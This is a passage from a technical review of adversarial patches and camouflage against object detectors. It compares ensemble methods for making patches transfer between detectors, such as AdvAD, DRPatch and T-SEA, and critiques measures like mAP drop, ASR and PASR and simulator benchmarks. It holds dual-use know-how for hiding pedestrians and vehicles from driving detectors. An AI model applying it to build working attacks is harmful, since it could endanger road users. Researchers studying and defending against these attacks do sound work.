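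Tan and colleagues found that adding a third surrogate did not improve transfer. Their patch made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 left held-out YOLOv4 with 44.05%. Adding Faster R-CNN to the ensemble made the attack much weaker, leaving YOLOv4 with 70.85%. The attack was slightly weaker even on a second version of Faster R-CNN with a different image encoder, where the figure rose from 71.98% to 74.95%.

They also printed the patches on T-shirts and took 160 video frames of each at 2 to 4 metres. The patch made on the two YOLO models succeeded in 30.62% of frames on YOLOv4. On Faster R-CNN, it succeeded in 21.25%, more than either patch made with Faster R-CNN as a surrogate (13.75% and 16.87%). Frames from the same video resemble each other, so these small differences may be due to chance, but the trials provide no evidence that the extra surrogate helped the printed patches.

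### AdvAD and the value of its adaptive weights

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, published in April 2026, presents an ensemble method called AdvAD. It also adjusts the weights at every step, but its formula moves them in the opposite direction from the min-max rule:

new w_k = w_k − η × ∂L/∂w_k

The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to w_k is L_k, so the AdvAD formula takes the most weight from the surrogate with the highest loss. Suppose two surrogates have equal weights and losses of 0.8 and 0.2. With a step size η of 0.1, the AdvAD formula changes the weights to about 0.47 and 0.53, while a min-max step changes them to about 0.53 and 0.47. The paper's stated aim is to stop models with large losses from dominating the optimisation. Over many steps, however, the formula could lead the optimiser to neglect the model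 on which the patch works worst.

The main AdvAD patch was optimised with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. SSD is the only held-out detector, and it processes the image in a single pass, as YOLO does. The table gives mAP on COCO photographs, and an asterisk marks a held-out result.

| Patch | Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | none | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% | 54.24% |
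| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 25.24% | 33.57%* | 37.47%* | 32.09% |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.22% | 34.41%* | 40.06%* | 34.23% |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08%* | 28.32% |
| AdvAD without adaptive weights | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.90% | 29.66% | 32.18%* | 28.58% |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, SSD | 33.09% | 33.87%* | 21.00% | 29.32% |
| AdvAD | Faster R-CNN, SSD | 28.15%* | 28.30% | 29.03% | 28.49% |
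| AdvAD | all three | 22.91% | 29.40% | 30.65% | 27.65% |

The averages overstate AdvAD's advantage in transfer, because AdvAD had access to Faster R-CNN and the two earlier methods did not. On SSD, which none of the three methods used, AdvAD beat the 2019 method by Thys and colleagues by 5.4 points and T-SEA by 8 points. That is a real improvement, but it was measured on only one held-out detector.

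The adaptive weights explain almost none of the improvement. Removing them raises mAP by at most 0.4 points on any detector, although the paper describes the weighting as important for balancing the surrogates. The second surrogate is a more likely cause, but the benefit depends on which model is used. The patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD left held-out Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 33.87%, no better than the 33.57% for the 2019 method on YOLOv5 alone. It also worked poorly against YOLOv5, one of its own surrogates, but reduced SSD's mAP to 21%. One model apparently dominated the optimisation, as might be expected from the weight formula.

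Adding the third surrogate improved the average by 0.67 points. It also left no held-out detector, so this result measures the patch's strength on the models used to optimise it, not transfer. The paper describes the two-surrogate version as preferable because the third surrogate adds a lot of computing time for a small gain.

A part of AdvAD that helps on the surrogates can reduce transfer to the held-out detector, SSD. Removing the loss term based on the predicted class made the patch five points weaker on Faster R-CNN but nearly two points stronger on SSD, where mAP fell to 30.29%. The paper describes high success in physical trials but reports no success rates for them.

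### Reweighting by progress

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, set the weights according to how the attack on each surrogate is progressing. Their method, DRPatch, calculates two factors at each step:

- The global factor g is the current loss divided by the detector's average confidence on clean images. It stays high if the patch has made little progress against that detector.
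- The local factor l is the current loss divided by a running average of earlier losses. It exceeds 1 if the attack has recently become weaker.

The weight of surrogate k is

w_k = exp(g_k l_k / τ) / Σ exp(g_j l_j / τ)

The parameter τ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences between the surrogates. Like the min-max rule, this formula gives more weight to the surrogates that are hardest to fool.

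The researchers used YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. The held-out detectors were YOLOv4, small versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, and the transformer-based DETR. These are the average precisions on the INRIA photographs:

| Patch made on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Average of four held-out detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 only | 2.68% | 22.51% | 39.41% | 12.11% |
| Faster R-CNN only | 7.55% | 7.09% | 18.47% | 12.38% |
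| All three, equal weights | 12.27% | 14.98% | 41.35% | 31.55% |
| All three, DRPatch | 5.90% | 1.86% | 15.38% | 5.66% |
| Plain grey control | 72.66% | 74.17% | 61.54% | 61.96% |

DRPatch reduced the average on held-out detectors to 5.66%, compared with 31.55% for the equal-weights patch. But the equal-weights patch is a weak baseline. The patch made on Faster R-CNN alone beat it on all seven detectors, so the equal-weights optimisation probably went badly. Against the two single-surrogate patches in the table, DRPatch's advantage on held-out detectors is only between six and seven percentage points. It was still the strongest patch on DETR, at 8.89% compared with 18.19% for the Faster R-CNN patch.

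On the three held-out YOLO detectors, the average was 29.1% with equal weights, 29.2% with the global factor alone and 26.7% with the local factor alone, but only 4.6% with both. The factors may work only in combination, or the optimisation that used both may have gone unusually well. Repeating each version several times would help to show which.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues also compared DRPatch with AdaEA, which weights each surrogate by how well attacks based on its gradient work on the others. The two methods performed almost equally on the held-out YOLO detectors, averaging 4.6% for DRPatch and 5.0% for AdaEA. DRPatch's clearest advantages were on surrogates, especially Faster R-CNN, where it left 15.38% and AdaEA left 34.01%. DRPatch also took about a third as long as AdaEA per pass through the training images.

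In 355 video frames of people wearing printed patches, DRPatch lowered the average on the three surrogates from 38.9% with equal weights to 22.5%, and the average on the three held-out YOLO detectors from 43.2% to 25.8%. The improvement therefore held for printed patches, but the reported figures do not include the strong single-surrogate patches.

### Choosing surrogates that differ

Weighting can only balance the models already in the ensemble. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, also address which models to include. They compare the gradients of two models, g_a and g_b, using cosine similarity:

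S = (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| × |g_b|)

A similarity of 1 means that optimising against either model changes the pattern in the same direction, and −1 means that the changes are in opposite directions. For surrogates A and C in the four-pixel example, the similarity is −4/15, or about −0.27, so the changes partly conflict.

The method starts with the least similar pair of models. It then repeatedly adds the model that is least similar to its closest match in the ensemble. From a pool of detectors, this produced an ensemble of YOLOv3, two Mask R-CNN detectors with different encoders, and the transformer-based ViTDet.

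Models this different often produce conflicting gradients. The method divides the camouflage into small squares, because two models' gradients may align on a car's roof but conflict on its doors. In each square, it transforms the gradients so that they don't conflict and none dominates by size, then adds them, giving more weight to the models that are hardest to fool. A second loss term disrupts the detectors' internal features, since different models may share these even when their final layers differ.

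In simulated scenes, the camouflage covered a whole vehicle and counted as successful if it lowered a detector's confidence below 50%. The team also wrapped a 1:18 scale model in printed camouflage and photographed it.

| Detectors | Simulator | Printed scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Held-out convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Held-out transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

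Success was higher on the held-out detectors than on the surrogates. The selection procedure picks unusual models as surrogates, and these may be harder to fool than the rest of the pool, so the difference does not mean that the camouflage worked better on unfamiliar models in general.

Removing the term for internal features reduced success by 13 points on held-out convolutional networks and 15 points on held-out transformers. Transfer therefore depended substantially on this term, and not only on the choice of surrogates.

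A separate test compared the method for combining gradients with a plain sum, using one detector and one segmentation model as surrogates. On two held-out detectors, the new method lowered average precision from 37.42% to 24.16% and from 41.22% to 28.84%. On two held-out segmentation models, it lowered IoU from 77.63% to 63.20% and from 36.57% to 27.05%. Unlike the AdvAD results, these figures support the claim that the method of combining surrogates can improve transfer, at least when the surrogates perform different tasks.

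An ensemble of Faster R-CNN and the closely related Cascade R-CNN transferred far less well than pairs of more varied models. Success rose as the ensemble grew from two surrogates to four, but a fifth added very little. Liu and colleagues explain that the fifth model's gradients were similar to those of the other four.

However, the most dissimilar models are not always the best surrogates. When Liu and colleagues used a single surrogate, a detector with the Swin encoder transferred better to convolutional networks than YOLOv3 did, and its gradients were also more similar to those networks' gradients. A single surrogate should resemble the likely targets, and each additional one should contribute something the others lack. In the four-pixel example, C is useful because it differs from A but resembles B. A model that resembled neither B nor any other plausible target would only make the optimisation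 harder.

*AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence based on generating many versions of a detector, states that each additional surrogate makes the optimisation harder because one patch has to hide the object from all of them. Its patches optimised against ensembles still worked on the undefended detector, especially when the ensemble contained only two generated models.

Other results on vehicle camouflage suggest that the attacker's goal also affects transfer. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) made camouflage using Faster R-CNN and ViTDet and reports that average precision on unseen detectors dropped by at least 47.1%. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) had the subtler goal of shifting the 3D box that a detector draws around a vehicle. Its camouflage generally failed on other detectors, with a final shift of at most 13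 centimetres. The paper suggests that each detector has its own way of turning camera images into 3D positions. Optimising against an ensemble helps little if its models do not share the weakness the attack needs.

### Varying a single surrogate

Suitable surrogates may be hard to find, and running several at once is expensive. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, instead create variety from one model, an approach they call self-ensembling. They compare making a patch to training a neural network. A network can memorise its training images, and a patch can similarly become too specialised for its surrogate. T-SEA borrows three techniques that developers use to prevent this in training:

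- It slightly changes the input photographs through cropping, rotation and adjustments to colour and brightness.
- It randomly changes the surrogate's layers. Many networks are made of blocks that add a correction F(z) to their input z, giving z + F(z). T-SEA changes this to z + rF(z), where r is a random factor that averages 1. If r is 0, the block has no effect, and if r is 2, its correction doubles. The patch therefore meets a slightly different network at each step.
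- It covers a random square of the patch during optimisation, so that the attack cannot depend on one small area.

T-SEA also reduces the optimisation step size more gradually than the 2019 method by Thys and colleagues, and pastes the patch into the training photographs at a smaller size, which favours broader patterns.

These two adjustments account for most of the improvement in the main test. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, the average mAP of seven held-out detectors was 36.46% under the 2019 method, compared with about 75% under a plain grey patch. The two adjustments alone lowered it to 16.59%. Adding self-ensembling lowered it to 9.16%, which accounts for 7.4 points of the 27.3-point reduction from the 2019 method.

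Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested each technique separately on YOLOv5. The held-out average fell from 48.25% to 42.42% with altered photographs, 39.40% with altered layers, 32.54% with the covered square and 19.59% with all three. The starting figures are labelled in the table as including the two adjustments, but they are identical to those for the 2019 method elsewhere in the paper, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain comes from self-ensembling.

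T-SEA improved transfer from all eight surrogates, but the choice of surrogate made a larger difference. The table gives the average mAP on the seven detectors held out in each case.

| Surrogate | Thys and colleagues | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46% | 9.16% |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75% | 10.91% |
| YOLOv4 | 36.17% | 14.18% |
| SSD | 51.61% | 19.29% |
| YOLOv5 | 48.25% | 19.59% |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19% | 40.28% |
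| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.90% | 42.35% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83% | 47.93% |

Patches made with T-SEA on YOLOv3 transferred less well than patches made with the older method on YOLOv2, YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN. Random changes to a surrogate produce variations of the same network, which may not include the features that another detector relies on.

The patches were also less effective on photographs from a different collection. With the T-SEA patch made on YOLOv5, that detector's mAP was 1.37% on INRIA photographs, which came from the same collection as the training images, and 37.28% on COCO photographs of people. The average mAP across the held-out detectors rose from 19.59% to 38.87%, still well below the 52.54% for the 2019 method.

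Later comparisons have been less favourable to T-SEA. In the AdvAD tests on COCO, it was slightly weaker than the 2019 method on all three detectors, perhaps partly because those tests averaged precision over every class of object, not just people. In the TriPatch comparison by Yan and colleagues, T-SEA left Faster R-CNN with 31.16% when that detector was also the surrogate, whereas Huang, Chen and colleagues had reported 3.08% for the same pairing. Because two tests of the same method can differ this much, small differences between competing methods are hard to trust.

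Researchers can also combine self-ensembling with several surrogates. AdvAD covers random parts of its patch during optimisation, and without this step mAP on held-out SSD rises by one point. Liu and colleagues also hide random parts of their vehicle camouflage, and without this step success falls by between six and seven points on both groups of held-out detectors. The technique adds almost no computing time, whereas each additional surrogate is another network to run at every step.

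## Measuring a patch on images before it is printed

Researchers usually test a patch digitally before printing it. They paste it into photographs not used in the optimisation, run a detector on them and compare the results with and without the patch. The people, lighting and camera stay the same from one patch to the next, and a test can cover thousands of scenes. But the score depends heavily on which models, photographs and control patches the researchers choose, and on what they count as an error.

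### mAP drop and attack success rate

The mAP drop is the detector's mAP without the patch minus its mAP with the patch. If mAP falls from 80% to 50%, the drop is 30 percentage points. Dividing that by the starting value gives a relative drop of 37.5%. A measure's name does not always show which one is meant. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* reports a "relative" mAP drop but calculates the plain difference.

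A patch can lower mAP by making the detector miss objects, report objects that are not there or draw boxes in the wrong place, and the mAP drop alone does not show how much each error contributed. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, therefore reports missed objects and false alarms separately. With its patch, the detector missed 41.3% of the objects and produced about one false alarm per image.

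The attack success rate (ASR) counts individual outcomes, so it needs a different definition for each kind of attack. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) gives three:

- For hiding attacks, ASR is the share of objects detected in the clean images that the detector no longer finds.
- For creating attacks, it is the share of images in which the detector reports additional false objects.
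- For altering attacks, it is the share of detected objects that the detector relabels as the class the attacker chose.

ASR is easier to interpret than mAP, but it requires choosing a confidence threshold at which a box counts as a detection. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for this reason.

### When a partial box counts as a miss

Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and on the patched image the detector returns a box covering only the upper 100 by 80 pixels. The returned box lies entirely inside the true one, so their intersection is 8,000 pixels, their union is 20,000, and their IoU is 0.4. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the person counts as missed, the returned box counts as a false alarm, and the attack counts as a success even though the detector found the person.

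Whether this is a real failure depends on how the system uses the box. An alarm that reacts to any person would still go off. A car that estimates distance from the lower edge of the box would place the person too far away, because that edge is 120 pixels too high.

Partial boxes affect mAP more when the score includes stricter IoU thresholds. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) made 375 patches on YOLOv7. The patches lowered mAP by an average of 27 points at a threshold of 0.5, but by 36 points when the score averaged ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Most of the extra drop must come from people the detector still found but boxed less accurately. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) points out that averaging avoids picking one threshold, but it also makes the score more sensitive to small position errors.

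In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested six detectors and five compact vision-language models, which return a box in response to a written request. To separate the possible failures, they recorded whether each model gave no box, a box on the patch or a box somewhere else. With the same patch and photographs, the attack on one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, succeeded 20.1% of the time at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 95.6% of the time at 0.9. The model returned a box in every case.

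### Fixing the error definition in advance

A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results could report either of those figures for the same patch. Choosing it beforehand, based on how people will use the detector, prevents this.

The confidence threshold has a similar effect. Raising it can only remove boxes, so fewer people count as detected even if the patch does nothing. *CDUPatch* found that its success rate rose as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.7, but took this as a sign of a stronger attack under stricter conditions. *DisPatch* (2025), a defence paper, counts a person as hidden unless the detector finds them with a confidence above 0.9, on the grounds that everyone in its videos is clearly visible. Under that rule, a detection with a confidence of 0.85 counts as a successful attack, though a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the person.

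For vision-language models, the definition also has to specify the wording of the request. Liang and colleagues rephrased the request to one model three times without changing the patch, and the success rate rose from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%.

### Control patches

A patch covers part of the object, and that alone can make a detector miss it, so measuring the effect of the pattern requires a plain patch as a control. Wu and colleagues optimised a patch to hide horses, and it lowered average precision for horses from 84.5% to 27.9%. A plain grey patch lowered it to 22.7%, so the optimised pattern was slightly less effective than plain grey.

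A patch can also lower a second model's scores just by covering part of an object, which can be mistaken for transfer. When Wu and colleagues tested a patch made on a version of Faster R-CNN against YOLOv3, average precision fell by 24 points, from 81.6% to 57.6%. The grey patch alone lowered it by 16 points. They also tried part of a Seurat painting that resembled one of their strongest patches. It was not consistently more effective than the grey patch, so the adversarial patch's effect did not come simply from its general look.

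No plain colour is a neutral control for every detector and set of photographs. In *Eigenpatches*, eleven shades of grey caused no loss of mAP on the INRIA photographs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports average mAPs of 50.5% with a white patch and 56.3% with random noise in the AdvAD tests on COCO. All 28 detectors in the Fraunhofer comparison were sensitive to mid-grey, possibly because developers often use it to fill empty areas in training images. Researchers should therefore run several controls on the same photographs and detectors as the patch.

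Evaluators also have to decide how to use the control result. Suppose a grey patch hides 40 of 100 people, and an optimised patch hides the same 40 and 30 more.

- The raw success rate is 70%, which credits the pattern with people whom any covering would have hidden.
- Subtracting the grey result gives 30%. No pattern could score above 60% this way, so a detector that copes badly with covering looks robust.
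- Liang and colleagues count only the people whom the model still finds under the grey patch, which gives 30 out of 60, or 50%.

The last method gives the most useful result, but it can include people the model misses when there is no patch. On photographs taken from cars, one model in Liang and colleagues' tests found the person in 305 images with the grey patch and only about 276 without it. So in at least 29 of the images used for its score, the model had missed the person in the original photograph. Requiring a detection in both the clean and the grey image would solve this.

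### Held-out models and photographs

Testing for transfer requires a held-out model that differs meaningfully from the surrogate. Wu and colleagues retrained several detectors from scratch, keeping the same designs and training photographs. Their YOLOv2 patch reduced average precision to 10.7% on the original YOLOv2 and 7.5% on the retrained copy. The patch therefore did not depend on one particular set of weights, but this result is little evidence of how it would perform against a detector with a different design.

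Testing a patch on held-out photographs shows whether it works generally or only on one collection. In Liang and colleagues' tests on photographs similar to the training images, patches succeeded about equally often against YOLO26s (65.3%) and RT-DETRv2 (61.9%). On street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, the same patches succeeded 38.7% of the time against YOLO26s and 80.4% against RT-DETRv2, a difference that tests on the first collection alone would have missed.

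The position of the patch also needs to vary. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) tried to suppress every detection in an image with one patch placed anywhere in the scene. A patch optimised in the centre of the image succeeded 95% of the time there, but only about 18% when moved by as little as one pixel. A patch optimised at random positions succeeded 72.1% of the time.

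### Several random starts

The same method produces a different patch each time because the starting pixels and the order of the photographs are random. Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran their method ten times, changing only the random seed, and the success rate varied by up to 3.75 percentage points. If two methods are compared using one patch each, a smaller difference than this may be due to chance.

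The 375 patches in *Eigenpatches* had a standard deviation of 3 points of mAP, although they came from five slightly different set-ups. If results follow a bell curve with that spread, two patches made by the same method will differ by more than 3 points about half the time. Reporting only the patch that tests best out of ten would overstate the method's performance by about 4.6 points on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the patch on one set of photographs and testing it on another, or by reporting the average and spread of all ten.

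### P3A and a stricter definition of success

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, published in August 2025, argues that mAP and ASR exaggerate the danger that patches pose to pedestrians. In its examples, a patch splits one detection into several boxes, such as one around the head and another around the legs, or leaves a single box that is too small. None of these boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the person, so mAP drops to almost zero. Every person still has at least one box, however, and the paper argues that a car would slow down or stop.

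Its alternative, the practical attack success rate (PASR), counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches their true box, so the 100 by 80 box in the earlier example would count as a failed attack. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. PASR is the share of successful images among those in which the detector originally found someone.

The researchers also designed an attack framework, P3A, which builds on T-SEA and uses one surrogate. P3A takes the most confident candidate boxes, multiplies each one's confidence by its IoU with the largest person in the image, and minimises the highest product. For example, a box with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.4 gives 0.36, while a box with a confidence of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.9 gives 0.54. The optimiser therefore lowers the second box's product, although the first box is more confident. The researchers chose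 the largest person because they are probably the closest to the car.

This loss does not fully match PASR. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.05 contributes only 0.045 to the loss, but the detector still reports it and the attack fails under PASR. The paper describes such failures, in which the patch leaves fragments around the person.

P3A also adds a padding step for high-resolution images. Pedestrians take up a smaller part of photographs taken from a car than people do in the INRIA training photographs, so P3A places some of the training photographs on a much larger blank canvas. A person 200 pixels tall fills a third of the height of a 600-pixel-high photograph, but a ninth once that photograph is on a canvas 1,800 pixels high. Enlarging the photograph instead would leave the proportion unchanged.

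### Results on 11 detectors and nine datasets

The researchers used INRIA photographs to make each patch on one of eight older detectors, then tested it on the other seven and on three newer detectors. The nine datasets are INRIA, COCO and seven collections of driving images. The driving collections are not independent, because two contain frames from the same KITTI recordings, one is a subset of another, and one is derived from another.

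The table gives PASR averaged over the surrogates, with the range for P3A.

| Test | T-SEA | P3A | Range for P3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older detectors, surrogate excluded | 44.4% | 52.0% | 31.2–85.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 33.9–46.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 34.2% | 38.4% | 34.5–43.2% |
| YOLO11 | 43.9% | 47.5% | 39.4–51.8% |
| Seven driving datasets | 46.1% | 54.7% | 44.9–66.0% |

The paper's headline results are a PASR of "up to" 52% across models and 54% across datasets, but these figures match the averages in the table, not the maxima. The highest result, 85.7%, is for a patch made on SSD and tested on the small detector YOLOv3-tiny. The lowest is for a patch made on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv4.

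A patch of random noise scores between 16.4% and 23.1% on the eight older detectors, averaging 19.9%. Optimising the pattern therefore adds about 32 points on average, but only about 8 for a patch made on YOLOv4 and tested on Faster R-CNN. The paper gives no noise results for the three newer detectors, on which P3A's lead over T-SEA falls to about four points.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of two methods. These results are for patches made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over the eight datasets other than INRIA:

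| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.7% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P3A | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

T-SEA is clearly stronger than the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues on mAP and ASR, but weaker on PASR, where it is only three points better than noise. This supports the argument that T-SEA often leaves a partial box. P3A comes first on all three measures, so its advantage here does not depend on a measure its developers designed.

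### PASR in crowded scenes

PASR combines a strict rule for each person with a lenient rule for each image, and its value depends on which has more influence. On the INRIA photographs, P3A's patches averaged an ASR of 49.5% and a PASR of 25.0%. On the driving datasets, ASR was similar at 53.1%, but PASR rose to 54.7%, slightly above ASR. Differences in the number and size of the people in the images probably explain much of the change.

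If each person in an image has a 10% chance of vanishing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people vanishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 10% for one person, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The patch is equally effective in all three cases, but PASR is more than six times higher with ten people than with one.

Crowding can also lower PASR. A person counts as hidden only if no box touches theirs, including a neighbour's box. If the ten people stand in five close pairs whose boxes overlap, the detector has to miss both members of a pair for either to count as hidden. The chance of this is 1% for each pair and about 5% for the whole image. The same patch and number of people can therefore give a PASR of 65% or 5%, depending on how far apart the people stand.

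The noise results suggest that the lenient rule matters a lot in driving images. The tests use the detector's own output on the clean image as the ground truth, including faint detections of distant people and any false detections. If just one of these disappears when the noise patch covers it, the whole image may count as a successful attack.

The paper defends the rule by arguing that a car that misses one pedestrian in its path can kill that person even if it detects everyone else. It also cites a US standard for automatic emergency braking that requires a perfect result in its tests. But PASR gives the same weight to a distant person on the pavement as to one in front of the car, and whether a car brakes should be tested on the complete system. Counting only the largest person, as P3A's loss does, would fit the argument better. Another option is to report PASR together with the success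 rate per person and the number of people per image. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by using only photographs of one person.

The rule that no box may touch the person has a drawback even without a crowd. If the detector draws a box around the patch instead of its wearer, PASR counts the person as found. Liang and colleagues consider such a box worse than no box, because the system receives a normal-looking detection with the wrong size and position.

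### From a digital score to a printed patch

A well-designed digital test can show that a patch's pattern, rather than its position or the area it covers, causes a detector to fail on a given set of photographs. In their 2026 tests, Bayer and colleagues used the same random positions for every patch, so the test images differed only in the patch's content. If a test includes held-out models, it can also show that one method transfers better than another.

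Testing a patch on digital images cannot show how often it will succeed once printed. Liang and colleagues did not print any of their patches, and explain that "physical" in their title refers to the kind of attack they had in mind. Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed patches that they had optimised while varying position but not colour or size. None of the printed patches brought the detector's confidence below the threshold, although the best had succeeded more than 70% of the time on digital images.

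P3A reports a small road test that allows a rough comparison between digital scores and printed patches. A vehicle drove towards a standing person at about 7 km/h, and the test measured the longest time for which the detector, apparently YOLOv4-tiny, did not find the person. The detector found the person reliably when they held a blank sheet of paper. The digital scores below are for patches made on YOLOv2, and the paper does not state which surrogate was used for the printed ones.

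| Patch | Digital PASR on YOLOv4-tiny | Longest time undetected on the road |
|---|---|---|
| P3A | 50.5% | 2.30 s |
| T-SEA | 44.1% | 0.30 s |
| NAP, an earlier natural-looking patch | 30.6% | 0.17 s |
| Thys and colleagues | 26.2% | 0.40 s |

The patch with the lowest digital score came second on the road. With so little footage, the order of the last three could easily be due to chance. But nobody could have predicted P3A's nearly eightfold lead over T-SEA from a six-point difference in their digital scores.

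## Testing in simulators, reconstructed scenes and controlled rooms

Printing every patch and photographing it from every distance and angle would take too long, so researchers have developed tests that fall between pasting a patch into a photograph and trying it on a street. These tests differ in how much of the scene is real, what the tester can change and how exactly someone else can repeat them.

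| Method | What is real | What the tester can change | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat overlay | The background photograph | Position, size, angle and colours of the pasted patch | Exact |
| Driving simulator | Nothing | Weather, sunlight, objects and camera position | Exact |
| Photographs of a printed patch | Everything | Very little once the picture exists | Exact for saved photographs, rough for new ones |
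| Reconstructed scene | The photographs used to rebuild the scene | Camera position, direction and zoom | Exact |
| Laboratory with a screen | The room, the camera and the displayed patch | Distance, angle, lighting and figure | Close |

### Photographs of printed patches

A photograph of a printed patch captures the effects of the printer, the light and the camera, so researchers don't have to model them. APRICOT, a dataset published by Braunegg and colleagues in 2020, has more than 1,000 labelled photographs of printed patches in natural scenes. Researchers can easily compare detectors by running any of them on these photographs. Comparing patches is harder because each photograph shows one patch from one position in one light, and a new patch needs new photographs.

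REAP, which Hingun and colleagues published in 2023, adds patches to real driving photographs and adjusts each patch to the scene's geometry and lighting. Testers can try a new patch without printing it, but the test omits the effects of printing the patch and recording it with a camera. *AdvScene* lists REAP alongside APRICOT as a benchmark of real captures, although in REAP only the backgrounds are real.

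Neither collection shows how the same patch performs as a camera moves past it. Taking such a series of pictures by hand is slow, and on a public road it can be dangerous.

### PADetBench

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, ran the whole test in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video game engine. They applied 23 published attacks to simulated vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, and tested 48 detectors. For each attack in the main test, they rendered 7,200 images by combining three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Every attack appears in the same conditions, down to the shadows, so differences between attacks cannot come from the weather or the camera position.

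The benchmark has 8,256 evaluations, each a run of one detector on one set of images. Of these, 1,152 use the main sets, 6,912 use smaller sets of 100 images to study the effect of conditions such as distance, and 192 cover traffic signs.

Lian and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) differently from most patch papers:

ASR = 1 − (recall with the attack / recall without it)

If a detector finds 90% of vehicles in the clean images and 60% in the attacked ones, the ASR is 33%. This is a relative drop in recall, so it is not comparable with the share of successful trials that other studies report. It also includes the effect of covering part of the object, because it compares attacked objects with clean ones rather than with the random-noise versions the team also rendered.

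The vehicle attacks lowered the average recall of some detectors by as much as 50%, while the person attacks lowered it by less than 20%. ACTIVE, a vehicle camouflage, had an attack success rate above 70%, but some other vehicle attacks did not reach 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks did better because they were optimised in 3D, whereas most person attacks are flat patches. Coverage may also explain the difference, since several of the vehicle attacks cover the whole body of the car and a patch covers only part of a person.

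Some of the weak results are also unsurprising because the attacks were made for other tasks. The vehicle group includes patterns made to fool models that estimate distance, and the person group includes one made to fool trackers and another made to fool systems that recognise the same person in different cameras. These patterns may still work on their original tasks despite low scores in PADetBench.

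The most robust detectors were recent YOLO models, RTMDet, DDQ (which uses a transformer) and a detector with the EfficientNet encoder. Lian and colleagues conclude that attacks have not kept up with detectors. However, they used existing patterns, most of them made on older models, and did not optimise new ones against each detector, so the benchmark mainly measures transfer. A detector can do well because it differs from the usual surrogates and still be vulnerable to a patch made on a similar model.

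The choice of measure may also affect the ranking. The paper describes the 0.5 in its main recall score as a confidence threshold, but in the standard version of that score, 0.5 is the minimum overlap (IoU) between the predicted and true boxes, and even boxes with very low confidence count. If the team used the standard version, a detector that returns many low-confidence boxes could keep a high recall under an attack that would hide the vehicle from any operator using an ordinary confidence threshold.

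Attacks were generally weaker in the simulator than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to newer detectors and stricter test conditions. Another possible cause is that the simulator does not reproduce the patterns accurately. As evidence of realism, they invite readers to pick out the simulated pictures from a set that is entirely simulated. This tests what people notice, but a detector may respond to details that people miss, such as how a game engine shrinks a distant texture. Photographs of the same printed patterns, taken from matching positions, would be better evidence.

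### Rebuilding a real scene

*AdvScene*, published in May 2026, combines real scenes with some of the control of a simulator. The tester photographs an object and its surroundings from many directions. Software then rebuilds the scene using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many soft-edged coloured blobs. The software adjusts each blob's position, size, orientation, colour and opacity until pictures rendered from the original camera positions match the photographs. It can then render the scene from other positions.

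An existing attack method makes the patch for one of the photographs, called the anchor view. The patch must then be attached to the object in 3D, which is difficult because only the anchor view shows the patch. If the patch is placed in front of a stop sign instead of on its surface, it can look exactly right in the anchor view but appear to slide off the sign when the camera moves.

To prevent this, the software builds the patch from two groups of blobs. The first group already forms the object's surface. The software can change the colour and opacity of these blobs but not their position, so the surface keeps its shape. They are often too coarse for the fine pattern of a patch, so the software adds a second, denser group on a plane fitted to the front of the object and lets these new blobs move only slightly.

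The software then adjusts both groups to reduce four kinds of error:

- differences from the patched photograph inside the patch area in the anchor view;
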